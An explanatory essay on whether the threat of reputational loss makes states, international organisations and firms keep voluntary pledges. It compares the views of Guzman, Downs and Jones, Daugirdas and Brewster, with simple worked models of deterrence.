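# Does the loss of reputation hold organisations to voluntary commitments, and does it still do so once a reputation is damaged?

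## Voluntary commitments and how a reputational penalty works

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about future conduct that no court or regulator can directly enforce. States, international organisations and companies all make them. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations has a "zero tolerance" policy on sexual abuse by its peacekeepers. In 1998 Nike's chief executive, Philip Knight, promised that the factories making the company's shoes would not hire anyone under 18. When such a promise is broken, usually no court will hear a case from the people who relied on it. Daugirdas explains in *Reputation as a Disciplinarian of International Organizations* that immunity usually keeps injured people from suing an international organisation in a national court, and the UN has no clear legal duty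 to prevent sexual violence by peacekeepers.

The usual explanation for why anyone keeps a pledge that has become inconvenient is that breaking it damages their reputation. An organisation here is any collective body that makes a pledge, including a state. Its audience is everyone who observes it and can treat it better or worse. A company's audience includes customers, investors, staff and banks, while the UN's includes member states, journalists and the general public. Reputation is what an audience believes about an organisation and uses to predict what it will do. Different audiences watch different things, so an organisation can have a good reputation with its shareholders and a terrible one with human rights groups.

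Much of the theory comes from the study of treaties, which, unlike voluntary commitments, are legally binding. This difference matters less than it seems, because often no court can compel a state to honour a treaty, and Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that almost the same reasoning applies to agreements that are not formal treaties.

### What counts as a reputational penalty

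A reputational penalty is the worse treatment an organisation receives because an audience now thinks less of it. Other harms can follow a broken promise, and their effects are easily mistaken for those of lost reputation.

Suppose one state promises another to keep its tariff on steel low, and then raises it. The injured state may raise its own tariffs in return, which is a reciprocal breach. It may also freeze a loan or impose sanctions, which is retaliation. A third state, which sells no steel, may learn of the broken promise and insist on stricter terms before it signs anything with the offender. Only this last response is reputational, because it comes from a changed belief about how reliable the offender is. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) draws the same three-way division. Legal penalties, such as fines, are a fourth category. When a regulator fines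 a company for fraud and some of its customers leave, only the loss of customers is a reputational penalty.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, give a practical reason for distinguishing loss of reputation from the injured party's own response. Researchers who find states cooperating without a central enforcer tend to credit reputation, and then recommend more transparency so that more states hear about each violation. If states were cooperating because they feared the injured party's response, the extra publicity will achieve nothing, because the injured party already knows about the violation.

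### The chain that has to hold

For reputation to deter a breach, five things must all be true:

1. Someone is likely to discover the breach and make it known.
2. The audience will blame the organisation for it.
3. The audience will then think less of the organisation than before.
4. The audience will act on that opinion, by leaving or by driving a harder bargain.
5. The people who decide whether to keep the pledge foresee all this, and care.

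Because a reputational penalty needs all five conditions, it is less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

Discovering a breach usually depends on outsiders. Stephan (2019), in *What Should We Ask Reputation to Do*, calls them reputational intermediaries and includes journalists, campaigning organisations and tribunals. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that a formal ruling is especially damaging to a state because it establishes with authority that a breach took place and publicises it. A pledge that no court can enforce will rarely get such a ruling, so reporters and campaigners have to establish and publicise the breach. They have less access, and the organisation can dispute their findings.

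Organisations often contest blame. When the American broadcaster CBS reported in 1993 that Indonesian workers making Nike's goods earned nineteen cents an hour, Nike at first disavowed responsibility for its suppliers' conduct, as Daugirdas recounts. Morse and Pratt (2019) observe that nearly all states offer some justification when they violate international rules, and interpret these justifications as attempts to limit the damage to their reputations. Sometimes the audience cannot tell whom to blame. Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that if buyers cannot identify the maker of a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales. The firms then share a collective reputation, and the one that cheated bears only part of the loss.

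Even a proven and admitted breach may not change opinion. Guzman gives the example of a state that neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials. Everybody expected this, so nobody learns anything new. The same reasoning raises the question of whether a breach would further damage the reputation of an organisation that everybody already distrusts. Audiences also disagree about what deserves criticism. For example, consumers may welcome a tough decision by the US drug regulator that pharmaceutical companies condemn.

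People can also think less of an organisation without treating it any worse. Daugirdas takes an example from the economic literature, in which an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and ruins a fishery downstream. The fishermen are furious, but they never bought anything from the company. Its plating is as good as before, so its customers have no reason of their own to go elsewhere. Harm to people who do no business with the organisation is called third-party harm, and it matters here because many pledges exist to protect such people.

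The UN's handling of cholera in Haiti shows a similar gap, though it concerns a harm rather than a broken pledge. Peacekeepers from Nepal brought the disease to the country in 2010. Daugirdas, in *International Organizations Accountability Symposium*, says the conditions for reputational pressure were in important respects the best possible, because the press and campaigners gave the case years of almost entirely hostile attention. The Secretary-General still took six years to apologise. He envisaged $400 million for a new approach to the epidemic, but states had provided about $10 million when she wrote. In her account, the UN accepted heavy criticism from journalists, academics and campaigners while taking care to stay on good terms with the states that supply its money and troops.

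Decision-makers may leave office before the reputational damage occurs. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects to models that treat a state as one very long-lived person. Governments make the decisions, and a government whose term ends in two years has reason to count only the damage in those two years.

### When keeping a pledge pays

In its simplest form, an organisation that cares only about costs and benefits keeps a pledge when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of discovery times the discounted future loss:

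$$G < p \times L$$

Here $G$ is the gain from breaking the pledge, net of any fines, retaliation or reciprocal breach. The chance of discovery is $p$, and for simplicity it covers blame as well, since a breach that comes to light and gets pinned on somebody else costs the organisation nothing. $L$ is the reputational loss, converted to its value today. If the audience's worse treatment costs $c$ a year for ever, starting next year, and each year of delay multiplies value by $d$, then

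$$L = c\,(d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots) = \frac{c\,d}{1-d}$$

Suppose an organisation could gain 50 now by breaking a pledge. If the breach were discovered, it would lose 20 a year for ever, starting next year. If each year's delay multiplies value by 0.9, the present value of that loss is 20 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 180. The organisation keeps its word only if the chance of discovery exceeds 50/180, about 28 per cent. With a lasting penalty of this size, even rather patchy journalism would be enough to meet that threshold.

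However, the result depends heavily on how long the audience remembers. If it forgets after three years, the loss is 20 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 49. This is less than 50, so the organisation breaks the pledge even when discovery is certain. A fourth year of memory raises the loss to about 62, which is enough to deter the organisation only if the chance of discovery is above 81 per cent. Brewster's point about governments also implies a smaller loss, because a government counts only the years it has left in office. With two years left, it counts 18 for next year and 16.2 for the year after. The total is about 34, so it breaks the promise even though the state as a whole would lose 180.

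Deterrence also depends on how impatient the organisation is. With a permanent penalty of 20 a year, even certain discovery does not deter an organisation that values a payoff a year from now at less than about 71% of the same payoff today.

Klein and Leffler worked out a version of this condition for firms that promise high quality, assuming that no government or other outsider enforces contracts and that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. Their other assumptions were as favourable to reputation as they could make them. Customers share what they learn at no cost, never forget, and all stop buying at once from a firm that cheats, so discovery is certain and the penalty is permanent. Even so, firms cheat if the price only just covers costs that they could recover by leaving the business, because a firm that earns no surplus from its customers loses nothing when they go.

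Honesty requires a price premium, which gives the firm extra income that it loses if it cheats. At an interest rate of $r$, the firm stays honest as long as one period's profit from cheating is less than $(1+r)/r$ times one period's profit from honest trade. At 5 per cent that multiple is 21, but if honest trade earns no profit, any profit from cheating is enough to tempt the firm. Klein and Leffler add in a footnote that cheating is more tempting, and the necessary premium higher, when customers forget past cheating or new customers have not heard about it.

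For other kinds of pledges too, the prospect of losing trust can deter an organisation from breaking its word only if it benefits from being trusted. According to Guzman, a state benefits because other states will offer larger concessions in exchange for a promise they believe.

### Breach, dilution and exit

An organisation that finds a pledge inconvenient can dilute it or exit from it instead of breaching it. A breach is conduct that contradicts a pledge still in force. Dilution means openly rewriting the pledge to allow conduct that would previously have breached it. Exit means openly withdrawing from the pledge or from the body that administers it.

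A shoe company that has promised to employ nobody under 18 may later want to employ sixteen-year-olds. It can hire them and say nothing (breach), announce that the minimum age is now 16 and then hire them (dilution), or announce that it no longer has a policy on age and then hire them (exit). The company hires the same teenagers in each case, but its audience learns different things. A breach may never come to light. Dilution and exit are public by definition, so the audience will almost certainly find out, but the company has not lied and can give its reasons, so the audience may well judge it more gently.

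In the example above, a breach that costs 20 a year if discovered, with a one-in-four chance of discovery, has an expected cost of 45. Rewriting the pledge, which everyone notices but which costs only 5 a year in lost goodwill, also costs 45 in total. Both cost less than forgoing the gain of 50. If the audience penalises rewriting any less than this, the organisation does better to dilute its pledge than to breach it, and anyone who looks only for breaches will find none.

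Conduct may stay the same after exit. Downs and Jones mention Richard Parker's conjecture about why some states kept complying with an international programme on dolphins and tuna fishing after suspending their formal participation. He thought they wanted to preserve their standing as reliable negotiating partners. Exit can also damage a different reputation from the one that breach damages. Brewster notes that a state may be excellent at keeping its obligations and still have a poor reputation as a global citizen because it declines to take on obligations.

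### Three views of the claim

There are three competing views of how reputation affects promises. Guzman argues that reputation deters states from breaking promises because the future value of being believed is often large enough to tip the decision towards keeping them. Downs and Jones argue that it deters weakly and unevenly, because audiences keep a separate reputation for each field and a breach in one need not lower trust in another, so $L$ in the formula is smaller than it looks. Daugirdas argues that fear for reputation can lead organisations to protect appearances, either by concealing what happened, which lowers $p$, or by decoupling, which means adopting a policy on paper while shielding daily operations from it. The views differ on how much markets and other states punish a broken promise, whether the damage spreads from one field to another, whether a threatened organisation changes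 its conduct or only its presentation, and how much of the apparent effect would survive without outside checks. They differ most about an organisation that has already lost its good reputation, which may have little left to protect or may have more reason than anyone to keep its word.

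## The view that reputation makes organisations keep their promises

Governments often obey international rules that they would gain by breaking. For some years the United States followed Bretton Woods monetary rules that limited its freedom of action, before breaking them in August 1971. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane tries to explain such behaviour while treating governments as selfish and calculating rather than honourable. He asks why they would act against their "myopic self-interest", by which he means whatever serves a government best on one issue considered alone.

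Fear of retaliation is part of Keohane's answer. A government that protects its makers of nuts and bolts with import quotas may lose foreign markets for its semiconductors. But retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, and if a violation does a little harm to each of many countries, none of them has much reason to retaliate. When Keohane wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and to no effect. Fear of setting a bad example is a weaker deterrent still. A government that breaks a rule may encourage others to do the same, but it bears only a small share of the resulting damage.

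A bad reputation, on the other hand, harms only the offender, which is why Keohane considers it more important. To show what a good reputation is worth, he borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a defective one will offer less than a sound car is worth, so owners of sound cars may refuse to sell. A dealer with a good local reputation can charge more because buyers believe him. States have the same difficulty with promises. If a government's partners cannot tell whether it means what it says, they will offer it worse terms or no agreement at all. Keohane points out that a government will find it harder to convince others that it is committed if nobody can observe its decisions, so the leaks that American officials complain about may have a benefit.

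Reputation only makes organisations keep their promises if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, watch each other's conduct and adjust their terms accordingly. Keohane compares this to societies without a state, where, according to the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson, people gossip about one another's character mainly to predict how each person will behave.

His evidence that governments hold back from openly breaking their commitments is suggestive. In the 1970s and early 1980s the United States protected its manufacturers largely by getting foreign exporters to limit their own sales, which got round GATT's restrictions without directly violating them. Import quotas would have needed no laborious negotiation and would have left more of the profit from higher prices in American hands. So the government accepted some disadvantages to avoid an open breach. But it may have feared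 retaliation as much as a bad reputation, and it still got its trade barriers.

### Why a firm gives up a quick gain

Klein and Leffler make the corresponding argument about firms. They call the price premium that keeps a firm honest "protection money", and find the idea in Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people had to trust them with precious metals.

An obvious problem with this is that if honest firms earn more than a normal profit, other firms will want to enter the business, and competition should eliminate the extra profit. Firms would then have nothing to lose by cheating.

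Suppose the premium earns an honest firm 50 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent, which makes this income worth 1,000 today. A new firm cannot win customers by charging less, because customers who understand its costs will take a lower price as a sign that it means to cheat. Firms therefore compete by spending money on things they could never resell, such as a shop sign or an advertising campaign. New firms stop entering once they have to spend 1,000 in this way to earn 50 a year, which is a normal return. No firm then makes extra profit, but one that cheats still loses the 50 a year and cannot get its 1,000 back. Klein and Leffler think this explains why firms pay celebrities to appear in advertisements that contain almost no information. The advertisement shows customers that the firm has spent a lot of money, which it can recover only by staying in business and keeping their trust.

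They also mention that unbranded aspirin had about 7 per cent of the ordinary market but only 1 per cent of the market for children's aspirin. They take this to mean that when a bad product would do more harm, parents pay for a brand whose maker has something to lose. The figures fit the theory, but they would also fit if parents were simply more nervous about their children and knew nothing about sunk costs.

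If disappointed customers stop buying everything a firm makes, not just the product that let them down, the firm risks its whole investment whenever it breaks a promise. A diversified firm is therefore easier to trust. But if everyone knows the date on which a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest. It will cheat in its last period, when it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality in that period, which leaves the firm with nothing to lose in the period before, and so on back to the start. Klein and Leffler avoid this conclusion by assuming that customers know the firm will close some day but not when.

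### Guzman's model, step by step

Guzman applies the same idea back to states and adds an account of how a reputation rises and falls. In his model, a state that has made a promise can keep it or break it. Breaking it may bring the state a net benefit, leaving aside any effect on its reputation. The cost of complying is the benefit the state gives up by keeping its promise.

Other states expect a state with a good reputation to keep its promise as long as the burden of doing so is no more than some amount $X$, and a state with a bad reputation to do so only up to a smaller amount, $Y$. "Good" and "bad" here describe only these expectations, not whether the state is admirable.

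The observers know what the state would give up by complying, so they have a definite expectation before it acts. If the state does as they expected, they keep their opinion of it, and perhaps hold it a little more firmly. The state loses reputation if it breaks a promise they expected it to keep, and gains some if it keeps a promise they expected it to break.

Keohane describes an agreement that makes a good test case. Members of the International Energy Agency promise to supply oil in an emergency to whichever members are shortest of it, and they cannot know in advance how much they will have to give up. Suppose that $X$ is 60 and $Y$ is 20, and that honouring the promise would cost a member 10 in a mild shortage, 40 in a serious one and 90 in a severe one. (The numbers are invented, and the model does not depend on them.)

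| Cost of keeping the promise | Member with a good reputation ($X = 60$) | Member with a bad reputation ($Y = 20$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (mild shortage) | Observers expect it to comply. Complying changes nothing, and a breach lowers its reputation. | Observers expect it to comply. Complying changes nothing, and a breach lowers its reputation. |
| 40 (serious shortage) | Observers expect it to comply. Complying changes nothing, and a breach lowers its reputation. | Observers expect a breach. A breach changes nothing, and complying raises its reputation. |
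| 90 (severe shortage) | Observers expect a breach. A breach changes nothing, and complying raises its reputation. | Observers expect a breach. A breach changes nothing, and complying raises its reputation. |

In the mild shortage, everybody expects both members to share their oil, so neither gets any credit for doing so. Guzman needs this result, because otherwise states could build a reputation by promising what they would do anyway. His example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Iceland would not have invaded anyway, so keeping the promise doesn't show whether it would keep a harder one. The same is true of a company that promises to carry on with what it already does. Easy promises still carry some risk, because breaking one is a surprise and damages a reputation whether it was good or bad.

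Refusing to share oil in the severe shortage is like neglecting the environmental treaty during a civil war. No one believes that either member will share its oil at a cost of 90, so the breach does not damage their reputations, though the countries left without oil may still retaliate. Those countries may also have expected the breach. If a state's partners can tell when it signs that it will probably back out in a crisis, they will give it little in return for its promise, so its unreliability in effect hurts it when it signs rather than when it backs out.

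The two reputations lead to different expectations only in the serious shortage, where the cost is 40. The trusted member gains nothing by complying but would lose standing by failing to, so reputation influences it only through the fear of loss. A distrusted member that shares its oil behaves better than expected and gains standing.

According to Guzman, one state will give up 40 to keep its promise when another will not because the two have different uses for trust. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to a state each time it negotiates. Ignoring discounting, a state that expects twelve more negotiations would give up as much as 60 to stay trusted, while one that expects only four would give up 20. Both might begin with the same good reputation, but when the serious shortage comes, the first shares its oil and the second keeps it. The other members then revise their opinion of the second,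 which makes its reputation more accurate.

Guzman admits that he makes strong assumptions about information. The most doubtful is probably that observers know what compliance costs. Suppose a member keeps its oil because sharing would cost it 90, for reasons its government would rather not discuss. If the other members believe the cost is 10, they will see the breach as gratuitous and trust the government less. In the model, a state that justifies a violation is trying to persuade observers that compliance would have cost more than they thought.

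### Punishment without an organiser

Cooperation is hardest to explain when there are many parties and each would like another to do the punishing. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008), a blog review of Guzman's later book *How International Law Works*, reports that he too thinks retaliation and reciprocal breach are not very effective in agreements among many states.

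He is more hopeful about reputation. In Brewster's summary of the book, each injured state revises its estimate of how likely the offender is to comply in future, and loses nothing by doing so. Suppose the offender gains 40 from a breach and each of a hundred other states loses 1. If a state would lose 3 by retaliating, none of them will do it, and the offender keeps its 40. But each of the hundred can trust the offender a little less and demand slightly better terms the next time they negotiate. If the offender loses 0.6 in each of these negotiations, it loses 60 in total. The states don't need to coordinate or make sacrifices for the common good, because each is only protecting itself from an unreliable partner. Having more parties increases the penalty, whereas it usually makes retaliation harder to arrange.

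This is the most original part of the case, and I think it holds for beliefs, but acting on those beliefs can have drawbacks. Brewster objects that shutting a polluter out of the next climate agreement would hurt everyone else as well.

The reviewer on Opinio Juris raises a different doubt, about the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The reviewer argues that the great majority of states sacrifice almost nothing by obeying this treaty, because they have nothing to gain from violating it. That makes it a real counterpart to the promise between Iceland and Lesotho. The reviewer still believes that these states earn some reputation by joining and complying. On Guzman's model they should earn none, at least for reliability, although they may well come to be seen as better global citizens.

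### One influence among several

Guzman's essay replies to *The Limits of International Law* (2005), in which the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that international law has far less effect than most international lawyers believe. They claim that customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of state practice, has no independent influence on what states do. They also doubt that treaties can solve problems that require many states to cooperate. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, a longer review of the same book, accepts their premise that states are rational and selfish and don't value obeying law for its own sake, but argues that their pessimism does not follow from it.

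Goldsmith and Posner use reputation to explain why two states keep a bargain with each other. When they turn to agreements among many states, however, they give several reasons for caution about reputation and then leave it out of their explanation. One reason is that states often care more about other things, including other kinds of reputation, such as one for toughness. Another is that states obey some treaties much more than others, which would be odd if reputation were the main reason they complied.

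Guzman replies that nobody ever thought reputation alone determined whether states keep their promises. Reputation "acts at the margin, like all influences". If breaking a promise means a reputational loss of 60, a state will break it for a gain of 200 but keep it for a gain of 40. The breach in the first case doesn't show that there was no reputational loss. His model also predicts uneven compliance, because the other consequences of breaking a promise vary so much. Ignoring an agreed border may start a war, so most states respect borders whatever they think of their reputations. Leaders may benefit from ignoring a human rights treaty. Guzman expects other considerations to outweigh legal obligations more often in national security than in trade.

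Goldsmith and Posner also borrow the argument of Downs and Jones that a state has separate reputations in separate fields. Guzman answers that this would make reputation stronger in some fields, as well as weaker in others. If observers judge a state on twenty decisions, ten about trade and ten about the environment, each trade decision makes up a twentieth of a single shared record but a tenth of a separate trade record. With separate records, a breach on trade therefore does more damage to the reputation that matters to trading partners, and a state that badly wants future trade agreements has more reason to keep its word on trade. Guzman is right but concedes a good deal, because if the same state has little interest in future environmental agreements, it has little reputational reason to keep the ones it has already made.

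The two sides also disagree about history. Goldsmith and Posner use case studies, including one of world trade, where they conclude that rules meant to solve problems of cooperation among many states have failed. Guzman calls this incorrect. GATT members regularly make concessions to one country without getting full value back from it, because they gain from what other countries concede, and he argues that a purely bilateral system could not work that way. He adds that one good counter-example can refute a claim as sweeping as theirs, which a few case studies can never establish. His point about method is fair, but his trade example shows only that many states can bargain successfully as a group, not that concern for reputation makes them keep the bargain.

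Neither side has given way. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Posner and Goldsmith (2021) maintain that their book "has aged well" and that the idealistic view it attacked cannot explain the turmoil in international politics. This does little damage to Guzman's argument, because he too assumes that states are selfish. Evidence that $X$ is usually small would damage it, but his essay does not estimate $X$ for any state. He calls the understanding of reputation at the time "primitive" and asks for quantitative research into how much difference reputation makes.

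## The view that reputation is a weak and patchy restraint

Downs and Jones were puzzled that states keep most of their treaties but break more than one would expect if every breach made every partner warier. They were also puzzled that the same state is often reliable under one agreement and unreliable under another. Partners who noticed this and still judged the state on its overall record would be ignoring useful information.

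They compare this to a woman paying a teenage neighbour to build her website. He calls himself an expert programmer but gets stuck on the simplest problems. If he has only just moved in, she may decide he is untrustworthy and drop her plan to pay him to look after her house and pets for two months. If she has known him since he was a child and he has always done his paid work well, she will conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks. She will hesitate to let him tutor her daughter in programming but will still leave him in charge of the house.

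Downs and Jones think that most states know each other well enough to judge each other's reliability separately in each field, so a state has a compartmentalised reputation.

### When a breach should lower trust

According to Downs and Jones, a breach of one agreement gives observers reason to trust the offender less to keep another only if the same or similar events make both agreements more burdensome to keep, and if the offender values the second agreement no more than the first.

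The first condition matters because promises become easier or harder to keep over time, and not all in the same way at once. A mild recession may affect a state's loan repayments in one way, its treatment of human rights in another and its control of pesticides in a third. Some agreements are also much harder to carry out than others. The United States, with its size and heavy border traffic, has far more trouble than Switzerland in detecting illegal trade in endangered species. If it lets some through, its creditors learn nothing about whether it will repay them.

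The second condition comes from the margin by which an agreement benefits a state. Suppose a pesticide treaty is worth 10 more to a state than it costs, and a trade treaty is worth 100 more. A plague of locusts then raises the cost of the pesticide treaty by 30, and the state breaks it. Its trading partners have two reasons to expect it to keep the trade treaty. Locusts do not raise the cost of low tariffs, and even if they did, an extra cost of 30 would not outweigh a benefit of 100. However, its partners in a second pesticide treaty, worth only 5 more than it costs, should expect the state to break that one too. So a state can break an environmental promise and keep all its trade partners, even if they have not forgotten or forgiven the breach.

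This second condition is slightly too simple. A breach of the treaty worth 10 shows that the cost rose by more than 10, possibly by much more. If observers are unsure how large such shocks can get, partners in a more valuable pesticide treaty also have some reason to worry, though less than the others.

Deterrence can be much weaker when a breach damages an organisation's reputation only in the field where it happened. In the earlier example, the organisation gained 50 from a breach and lost 180 through damage to its reputation. If partners in the same field account for only a fifth of that loss, and partners elsewhere don't react, the organisation loses 36, which is less than it gained.

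Downs and Jones expect reputation to support compliance most strongly in trade and security agreements, because recessions and wars affect many other agreements too. They expect it to have the least effect on environmental and human rights agreements. They also find that it protects strong partners better than weak ones. When a state breaks a promise to a small partner, its large partners can assume that it values them more, but its other small partners should worry. Downs and Jones make the same point about firms: breaching a contract with the most important client does more damage than breaching one with a minor client. On that reasoning, reputation gives very little protection to a company's promise to people who buy nothing from it.

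### How good the evidence for compartments is

When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation knew about both records but planned according to the US record with their own organisation. Both promises were simply to pay money, so a general reputation for paying ought to have covered both.

The other main example is weaker. NATO members fought together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over banana sales, and American complaints about European protectionism had little effect on the conduct of the war. But the allies badly wanted to win, and might have fought together even if the banana dispute had made them trust each other less.

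Downs and Jones argue that when states punish an offence in one field with measures in another, they are usually trying to coerce the offender rather than reacting to lost trust, so such sanctions are weak evidence that a bad reputation spreads between fields. They suggest telling the two motives apart by where a state cuts back cooperation. A state that fears another breach will cut back where that breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to force a change of behaviour will cut back where this hurts the offender most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) over human rights, but did not at the same time threaten to keep it out of environmental or arms agreements. That looks like pressure rather than a belief that a government which mistreats its citizens will also cheat on tariffs.

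Guzman argues that separate records can make reputation stronger in some fields, but he admits that where a state's standing is poor, it may have little to protect and may find a good reputation not worth building. His second reply, which Brewster quotes from Guzman's later book, is that the damage spreads like ripples on a lake, largest at the point of the breach and smaller further away. The reasoning is that a state that breaks one promise probably cares less about the future in general, which would affect all its promises.

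Brewster doubts that breaking an agreement in one field always makes a state less trusted in others. Suppose voters elect a Green Party government, which then breaks a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation. Other states should trust it less on trade but more on environmental treaties. The breach shows that the government has different aims from its predecessor, and it may respect rules just as much. Guzman's claim that distrust spreads is plausible when a breach shows impatience or carelessness, but not when it shows a change of policy. Researchers have since used surveys to test whether distrust spreads between fields.

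How much breaking one commitment damages a company's reputation for keeping others probably depends on who is judging the company. A bank that lends to a supermarket has no reason to charge more when the supermarket misses its target for plastic packaging, because missing the target costs the supermarket little, whereas defaulting on a loan could ruin it. The bank employs people to make this distinction, but most shoppers don't make it and may simply come to dislike the brand. Downs and Jones concede that their theory requires observers to process a lot of information, and that even states may not draw such fine distinctions. They also expect states to take time to develop separate reputations for different kinds of commitment, which leaves new states with more to lose from any one breach, and the same should be true of young companies.

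### Leaders who will not pay the whole cost

Compartments limit how far the damage spreads, whereas Brewster's first argument, about governments that will soon leave office, concerns how much of the damage the people in charge will feel. She adds that a government's concern for its reputation varies during its term. A US president, for example, may care more about the country's standing abroad in the first year than in a re-election year.

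Political parties outlast their leaders, and Brewster grants that a party may restrain a president who cannot run again, but parties also have to win elections, which shortens their horizons too. Researchers also can't work out a leader's horizon from how long he eventually stayed in office. Gerhard Schröder was Chancellor of Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose in 2002, and he may have expected it himself. A secure dictator may care about his state's reputation for decades, then stop caring when an uprising begins.

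*State Reputation as a Public Good* applies the argument to the groups that influence a government. Every group benefits when other states trust its country, but each would prefer the others to bear the cost. If the government kept its trade promises, for example, steelmakers who want a tariff would lose the tariff's whole benefit, while all the country's exporters would share the benefit of being trusted. The paper therefore predicts that states will not generally keep costly promises for the sake of reputation. It allows for exceptions where particular groups can capture the gains or domestic politics reliably gets the groups to cooperate.

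Brewster (2021), in *Reputation, Self-Esteem, and Competitive Rewards*, suggests that governments that are proud of disrupting international norms can turn foreign condemnation into praise at home.

Short horizons affect companies too, but companies have a partial remedy that governments lack. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn long after its present managers have left. In the earlier example, a breach gains 50 now and costs 180 in lost future trade. A government with two years left counts only about 34 of that loss, so it goes ahead. A chief executive with two years left who owns 1 per cent of the shares gains 0.5 from the breach but loses 1.8 as soon as investors learn of it and understand what it will cost, so she has good reason to keep the promise.

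This works only if the news comes out before she sells her shares. If it takes five years to emerge, or if most of her pay is a bonus on this year's profit, she looks no further ahead than a minister does. Companies also have counterparts to the steelmakers and exporters, such as a division that has to meet its own sales target and bears the cost of a pledge that benefits the whole brand. Head office, if it wants to, can overrule the division more easily than most governments can overrule an industry.

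### New governments and old records

Brewster's second argument is that a breach harms a state's reputation less when its government may soon change. Elections are easy to follow, and if observers expect the new government to behave differently, they learn less from the old one's record about how the state will act.

Many commentators argued that the Bush administration had damaged the United States' reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions in its treatment of the detainees at Guantanamo Bay. Brewster shows that the difficulty of repairing this damage depends on where observers place the blame:

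- If they blame the administration, a new one with different views can repair the damage fairly easily.
- If they blame the voters for supporting such policies, repair will take longer, because voters have to elect more moderate leaders several times.
- If they blame a constitution that gives presidents so much freedom in wartime, repair may require constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

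The view that reputation deters breaches faces a problem whether others blame a state's breach on the administration or on the constitution. If they blame the administration, the next government hardly suffers. If they blame the constitution, the damage lasts, but no single government can do much to change the state's reputation, so it has little reason to try. Reputation then helps others predict whether the state will comply without giving it a reason to.

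In her 2021 essay, Brewster applies this to the World Health Organization, which the United States left and then rejoined under President Biden. She doubts that rejoining would restore the United States' reputation for reliability. If large swings between administrations have given the country a reputation for being erratic, observers would already expect good conduct from some presidents.

Other research supports her view that observers distinguish leaders from states, although it concerns crises rather than promises. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, report that leaders acquire international reputations from what they do abroad. They argue that a leader's choices at home may matter just as much. If so, a new leader with a domestic record already has some reputation abroad.

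This objection applies only partly to companies. Investors and lenders follow changes of management closely and may well give a new chief executive a fresh start. Customers mostly know the brand, and many could not name its chief executive. Their distrust can therefore outlast the managers who caused it. This makes the penalty larger but gives a new manager less hope of regaining customers' trust quickly.

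Owners who are about to sell a company still profit from having kept its promises, because a buyer will pay more for a trusted brand, whereas a defeated government gets nothing for the good name it hands over. But the buyer may have no interest in the pledge, and can announce new policies as soon as the sale is complete. That would be dilution or exit rather than breach, and customers may accept it more readily from a new owner.

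### Why excluding a polluter can defeat the purpose

Brewster's third argument is that reputation is a poor way to protect public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute.

Brewster summarises the Kyoto Protocol as requiring its developed members to bring their greenhouse gas emissions back to 1990 levels. She expected some to miss the target, but not that the others would shut them out of later environmental treaties or make it harder for them to rejoin. Excluding them would do more environmental harm than the original breach. Offering them aid or easier targets might be more sensible, but that is close to rewarding them. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has the same problem, because expelling a state that seeks a bomb frees it from its promise not to build one.

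Concern for reputation may even keep states out of such agreements. A government that wants a perfect compliance record can refuse to join if the target looks hard to meet, or negotiate for an easier one. The problem is greater for voluntary commitments, because an organisation that writes its own pledge can set the target as low as it likes.

Exclusion from an agreement on a public good would deter an offender only if it also stood to lose something elsewhere, for example in trade. That requires distrust to spread between fields, so Brewster's objection holds only to the extent that reputations in different fields stay separate. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* also disputes the premise that exclusion from future treaties is the only reputational harm, and proposes that violations of international law can act as focal points for identifying a security threat. A state might then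 worry about being treated as dangerous even when nobody wants to exclude it from an agreement. That could matter for weapons, but it is hard to see how it would deter states from missing emissions targets.

Ordinary customers do not face this problem, because leaving a polluting manufacturer for a cleaner one both punishes the polluter and reduces pollution. The problem returns when companies make a pledge together. If an industry scheme to limit pollution expels a member for polluting, that member no longer has a promise to keep, and the scheme covers less of the industry. Its organisers therefore have a reason to keep offenders in and say little about what they did.

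### A theory that can explain every outcome

In 2002 the Bush administration raised tariffs on steel, in violation of WTO law. Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, argues that Guzman's theory is consistent with two opposite accounts of what followed. Other states may have concluded that the United States disregards its agreements in general, which would make it harder for several later administrations to negotiate. Or they may have concluded only that it is unreliable on trade in politically sensitive products such as steel and textiles. Since the theory does not predict how much reputational harm a violation will cause, a supporter can call the harm large whenever a state complies and small whenever it does not. Brewster says that scholars have turned reputation into an "error term", which absorbs whatever the rest of a calculation cannot explain.

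This is the strongest of her four arguments against confident claims about how much cooperation reputation can sustain. Guzman's model gives no way to find out how much a state will give up to keep its word. Later research has not solved this problem. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of newer books, concludes that they still do not fully explain how observers draw inferences about reputation, and that they concentrate on reputations for resolve and neglect other kinds.

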